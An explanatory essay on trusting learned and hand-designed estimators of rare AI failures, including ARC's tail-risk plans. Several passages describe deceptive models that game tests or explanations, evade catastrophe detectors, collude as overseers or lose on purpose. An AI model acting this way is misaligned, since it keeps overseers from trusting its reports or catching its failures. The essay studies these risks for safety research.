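Nobody can check a trained predictor step by step, as readers can with 504aldo's program, so the main reason to believe its estimates is that earlier ones were accurate. But the network under study may have a good record too, and developers want an estimator because they don't consider that record enough. This suggests a regress argument against learned estimators:

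1. A network's good behaviour in tests doesn't show why it behaves well, so it is weak evidence about cases that the tests left out.
2. A learned estimator is also a network, and people trust it because it did well in tests.
3. Its record is therefore weak evidence about the cases that its own tests left out, and developers still depend on a network they can't vouch for.

Developers already use networks to judge other networks. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to interpret other models and monitor their written reasoning before AI coding agents became popular in late 2025. Anthropic has also built agents that audit models for misalignment.

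### Where a chain of judges can end

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) formalises the argument, which it traces to a "verifier regress" that Yampolskiy described in 2017. The paper builds on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. If one AI system supervises another, the same undecidable question arises about the supervisor, so any finite chain of supervisors has an unverified one at the top.

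This result concerns certainty about every possible program, which an estimator doesn't need to be useful, so it doesn't settle whether a fallible estimator can reduce risk. The failure probability of one fixed network on a finite set of inputs can in principle be computed by running every input, but this would take far too long.

*Grading the Graders* (2026) recommends asking what ends a particular chain of judges. A chain can end in a procedure that always decides a limited class of questions correctly, in a definition, or in an agreed standard such as a unit of measurement. The chain for an estimator of common failures can end in counting, since anyone can run a network 10,000 times and compare the number of failures with the estimate. That many runs are too few to measure the rate of a failure that happens once in a billion uses, so the chain for an estimator of such rare failures has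 to end in something other than counting.

### Testing the premises

Tests can be strong evidence that a network behaves well, even if they don't show why. A million runs without a failure put a useful upper bound on the failure rate for inputs of that kind. Tests are weak evidence about rarer failures and about unfamiliar inputs, such as documents from 2032.

The problem would also matter less if people could read networks directly. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that networks seem opaque largely because researchers have had bad tools. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such readings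 can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that detects pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron. If people learn to read networks reliably, they will be able to read learned estimators too, but will need them less.

A model and a predictor of its behaviour are trained differently, so people need not trust them for the same reason. Winer of ARC distrusts a model's weights because training has optimised them to look good to people. A predictor is trained to match measured numbers, which is a better reason to trust it if the measurements are right. But if failures are rare, nearly every label would be zero, so training would reward the predictor for reassuring answers.

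### Reasons to trust the estimator more

Even if people trust both the estimator and the network it evaluates because of their records, the estimator's record could be better evidence. One possible reason is that an estimator can be smaller than the network, and so easier to study. This helps only if a small estimator is accurate enough, and the evidence on that is mixed. Unterthiner and colleagues predicted accuracy well from only 56 statistics, but Pepper's direct predictor was about 23 times as large as each network it evaluated and still did worse than a formula. Verbalizers start as copies of the model they describe, so they are no smaller. Even a small network can be hard to understand, since ARC still can't fully explain one with 432 parameters.

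An estimator's narrow task might also make it less likely to develop goals of its own. This is plausible for a model trained from scratch to output a single number, but less so for a fine-tuned language model, which starts with what it learned in its original training. There is little direct evidence on how much a narrow task helps.

An estimator that takes no actions can do harm only through how people use its estimates. If a developer would have released a model anyway, a useless estimate only wastes some compute. A falsely low estimate of risk is dangerous because it could persuade the developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

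*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI overseers smart enough to matter would probably collude. It compares them to a city of feuding sociopaths whom a few children are supposed to govern, which is an analogy rather than experimental evidence. The argument concerns systems that can plan, so it might apply to a language model that reads another model's activations, but not to a predictor that turns 56 statistics into one number.

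Another reply is that developers can check a learned estimator on more common events. If they ran each of 50 new networks a billion times, a failure with probability 10⁻⁷ would occur about 100 times per network, often enough to check the estimate. Accuracy from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷ would be some reason to trust the estimator at 10⁻⁹. But this again assumes that untested cases resemble tested ones, which is the assumption at issue in the regress argument. In Wu and Hilton's study, a curve that fitted the bulk of a language model's scores did not fit the tail. A failure that depends on a hidden trigger may also have nothing in common with the failures that developers can count.

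Finally, an unreliable judge can still be useful if its errors are unrelated to those of the network it judges. Error-correcting codes in data storage rely on a similar principle. If three copies of a bit are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But in *Godzilla Strategies*, an online discussion about using one AI to oversee another, a sceptic points out that AI alignment has no theory as solid and well understood as the one behind these codes. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) adds that using a second model doesn't by itself make errors independent, and on exam-style questions language models often make the same mistakes.

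A learned estimator can therefore do more than move the problem when failures are common enough to count. Developers can then measure how accurate the estimator is on new networks, and an accurate one reduces the problem even if nobody knows how it works. For failures too rare to count, the replies to the regress argument depend on unverified assumptions, so the argument mostly holds.

### The same test for a hand-designed estimator

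A hand-designed estimator avoids the regress if people can justify its steps without relying on its track record. Cumulant propagation on wide random networks comes close, because theorems cover much of its behaviour, but it still runs on software that people have to trust. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof-solving, recalls Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that reading a program isn't enough to trust it, because the tools that compile and run it could be faulty. Learned estimators have this problem too. But compilers have had many other users to expose their faults, and nobody has optimised them to make a particular AI model look safe.

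ARC's plan for trained networks requires more trust because a learning process would produce the explanation. Winer says some people ask whether ARC is in effect training a second model that it knows to be honest, which he calls "very loosely correct". He expects that, for economic reasons, developers will use the mechanistic model to align an ordinary neural network and then deploy the ordinary network.

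A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked why a model that games behavioural tests would not also learn to game the explanation. Christiano replied that a bad model can behave exactly like a good one during training, so no loss based on that behaviour could distinguish them. He said an estimate based on the model's mechanism could still depend on what the model would do in other situations, but ARC would still have to check its method against a model that was deliberately trying to get a low loss.

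### Defining a catastrophe

A hand-designed estimator of catastrophic failures also needs a catastrophe detector. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* assumes a detector with a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, which a useful model would almost never trigger. ARC concedes that it doesn't know how to build such a detector.

Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine the stronger model's proposed actions. The weaker system would get more time to think, and it could question the stronger model, run experiments to check its claims, and flag anything it didn't understand.

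The detector could still miss catastrophes, but even a low detection rate may be enough. Suppose a deceptive model attempts a catastrophe once in a million uses, and the detector recognises one attempt in a million. The probability of a detected catastrophe is then 10⁻¹² per use. A good enough estimator could distinguish this from the even lower rate of a benign model. In an online discussion of ARC's proposal, one of its authors says that a one-in-a-million chance of catching a given catastrophe would be fine. But if the detector has no chance of recognising some kinds of catastrophe, and the model can identify them, the model could cause them without being detected.

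False alarms could also hide the difference. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless output in a billion, even a benign model would have an estimated catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁹, which is 1,000 times the deceptive model's rate of detected catastrophes.

The regress argument also applies to ARC's plan, because the detector would contain a learned model that people trust based on its track record. Matolcsi asked in 2025 how anyone could be sure that this model would stay trustworthy while it ran for a very long time and debated with copies of itself.

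ARC hopes to make detectors more robust with mechanistic anomaly detection. This would distinguish an action that looks harmless because it is harmless from one that the model chose because it would look harmless. Winer says nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested existing methods in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) and found that some detectors did well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

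Another reader of *Returning to ARC* doubts that a model's computation contains the relevant facts. Following an instruction literally may be helpful or negligent, depending on what the person meant and how the result affects others, and these facts are not in the weights. The reader accepts that a mechanistic explanation could provide strong assurance about narrower questions, such as whether a system accessed data it shouldn't have. A learned estimator also needs facts from outside the model, because someone has to decide which outputs count as failures when labelling its training data.

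### Facts that only data can supply

ARC's estimator would also need a description of the inputs a model receives in use. Winer would estimate this description from real samples and then calculate the model's behaviour without sampling it. Suppose each input is one number from a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, and the model fails on inputs above 3. If the true mean is 0, the failure probability is 0.135%. Running the model on 1,000 samples would typically produce only one or two failures, so the estimated failure rate would typically be off by about 86%. Calculating the failure probability from a mean estimated with the same samples reduces the typical error to about 10%. But this assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve. If 1% of them exceeded 3, the calculated probability would be about a seventh of the true rate.

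Correlations in the data can cause much larger errors. In an example from Matolcsi, a model fails on prompts that have all three properties of being extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property occurs in two of every 10,000 prompts and the properties are independent, the failure probability is 8 × 10⁻¹². If the three always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. Studying the model may not reveal which figure is closer to the truth, because the correlation depends on what people write. Matolcsi says that ARC accepts this and aims to account only for the correlations that the model has learned.

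Matolcsi called the problem of empirical regularities his biggest fear about finding explanations. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words usually appeared together in its training data. The full reason involves American political history, which the network doesn't contain, so an explanation of the network has to take this regularity as given. But an explanation could then also take it as given that the model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to, which is exactly what a safety estimate needs to explain. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which regularities an explanation may take as given.

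Christiano (2026) proposes learning facts about the data but explaining all of the model's computation. For example, the estimator could learn from data that "Obama" follows "Barack", but it would then have to derive the model's behaviour from such facts and the weights.

Christiano also argues that favouring simple facts during learning would rule out the dangerous ones. The fact about "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny share of a model's parameters. The claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learning process biased toward simple facts would not learn it as a fact about the data.

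This is clearer than ARC's position in 2025, but it is still untested. Christiano thinks ARC could test it fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't yet do. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he acknowledges that the learned facts about the data would need to generalise well. ARC's estimator would therefore still depend on machine learning working beyond its training examples. But the learned facts would describe the outside world, which, as Winer argues, has not been optimised to fool people, unless someone has poisoned the data.

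One could avoid real data by using a generative network to define the inputs formally. A participant in the discussion of Matolcsi's post objected that this only moves the problem, because at some point a network has to learn from real data.

### Readable rules and readable answers

ARC's plan would give people little insight into a model, even though its estimator would be an explicit algorithm rather than a learned one. People could read the estimation rule, but perhaps not the explanation of the model. ARC wants a full understanding that an algorithm can use, whereas most interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that humans can follow.

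In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano accepts that the estimator would never report that a model is "trying" to do something. If a chess program sometimes lost on purpose, the estimator would assign it a lower chance of winning in those games but would not give the reason. The estimator might help someone extract the rules of chess, but only in answer to a precise question, and it could not explain the rules to a person.

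A learned estimator can answer in plain language, as the verbalizers do, but a readable answer doesn't show what it is based on. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes an earlier example of this problem. Researchers found combinations of neurons that seemed to represent single concepts, and used smaller AI systems to map them. One combination seemed to mean "God", but researchers later found that such a combination might respond to any vaguely religious text, or even to text with no logical connection to religion. Different teams also produced different maps of the same model.

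One advantage of plain-language answers is that people can test them. Someone who reads that a feature means "God" can look for texts that activate it and see whether they fit. A bare probability of 10⁻⁹ gives people much less to check, whether it comes from a formal rule or from a predictor trained on weights.

The table shows what users of three designs would have to take on trust.

| | Amortized predictor | Language model that answers in words | ARC's planned estimator |
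|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | the judge that labelled the training networks | its own reading of the question | the catastrophe detector |
| Which inputs matter | the input distribution used for labelling | the situations that people ask about or sample | a description learned from real data |
| How it reaches an answer | its record on other networks | its honesty and its record on answers that people can check | a readable rule and an explanation that people may be unable to read |
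| Rare failures | accuracy on common failures carries over | it recognises the failure and reports it | the explanation includes every important correlation |

Cumulant propagation on random networks requires much less trust. Its users rely on published mathematics, the code, the input distribution and the assumption that the weights are random, but the networks that people need to trust are trained.

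### ARC's chances

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of meeting the goals he defines in *Returning to ARC* before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. ARC would have to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, using methods that work on models trained on real-world data. It would also have to use the resulting estimates to answer questions that sampling cannot answer but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

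He thinks the project is worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Allowing for the low odds of success, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

Matolcsi recalls that when he worked at ARC, its researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. He is far more pessimistic, but thinks the research could still produce a useful technique. In *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a reply to a reader, he counts Wu and Hilton's study as a negative result for ARC because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. He adds that these were only the first experiments and are not conclusive.

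A mathematician who spent about three months at ARC left convinced that its attempt to combine logic with statistical reasoning made no sense. He now thinks the approach raises interesting questions, but he does not yet find ARC's results exciting enough and doubts that the approach can overcome the cryptographic obstacles.

In the discussion of ARC's tail-risk proposal, a critic worries that a purely algorithmic method would have to meet a very high standard of accuracy on questions that require understanding the input. For example, a model might invent fake instructions for making a bioweapon to help a novelist, but never give real ones. An estimator that couldn't tell the two apart would greatly overestimate the risk. One of the proposal's authors agreed that everything working as hoped was "not that likely". He said that if it doesn't, ARC is open to learning some of what it needs empirically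 and using an explicit algorithm only for the final step.
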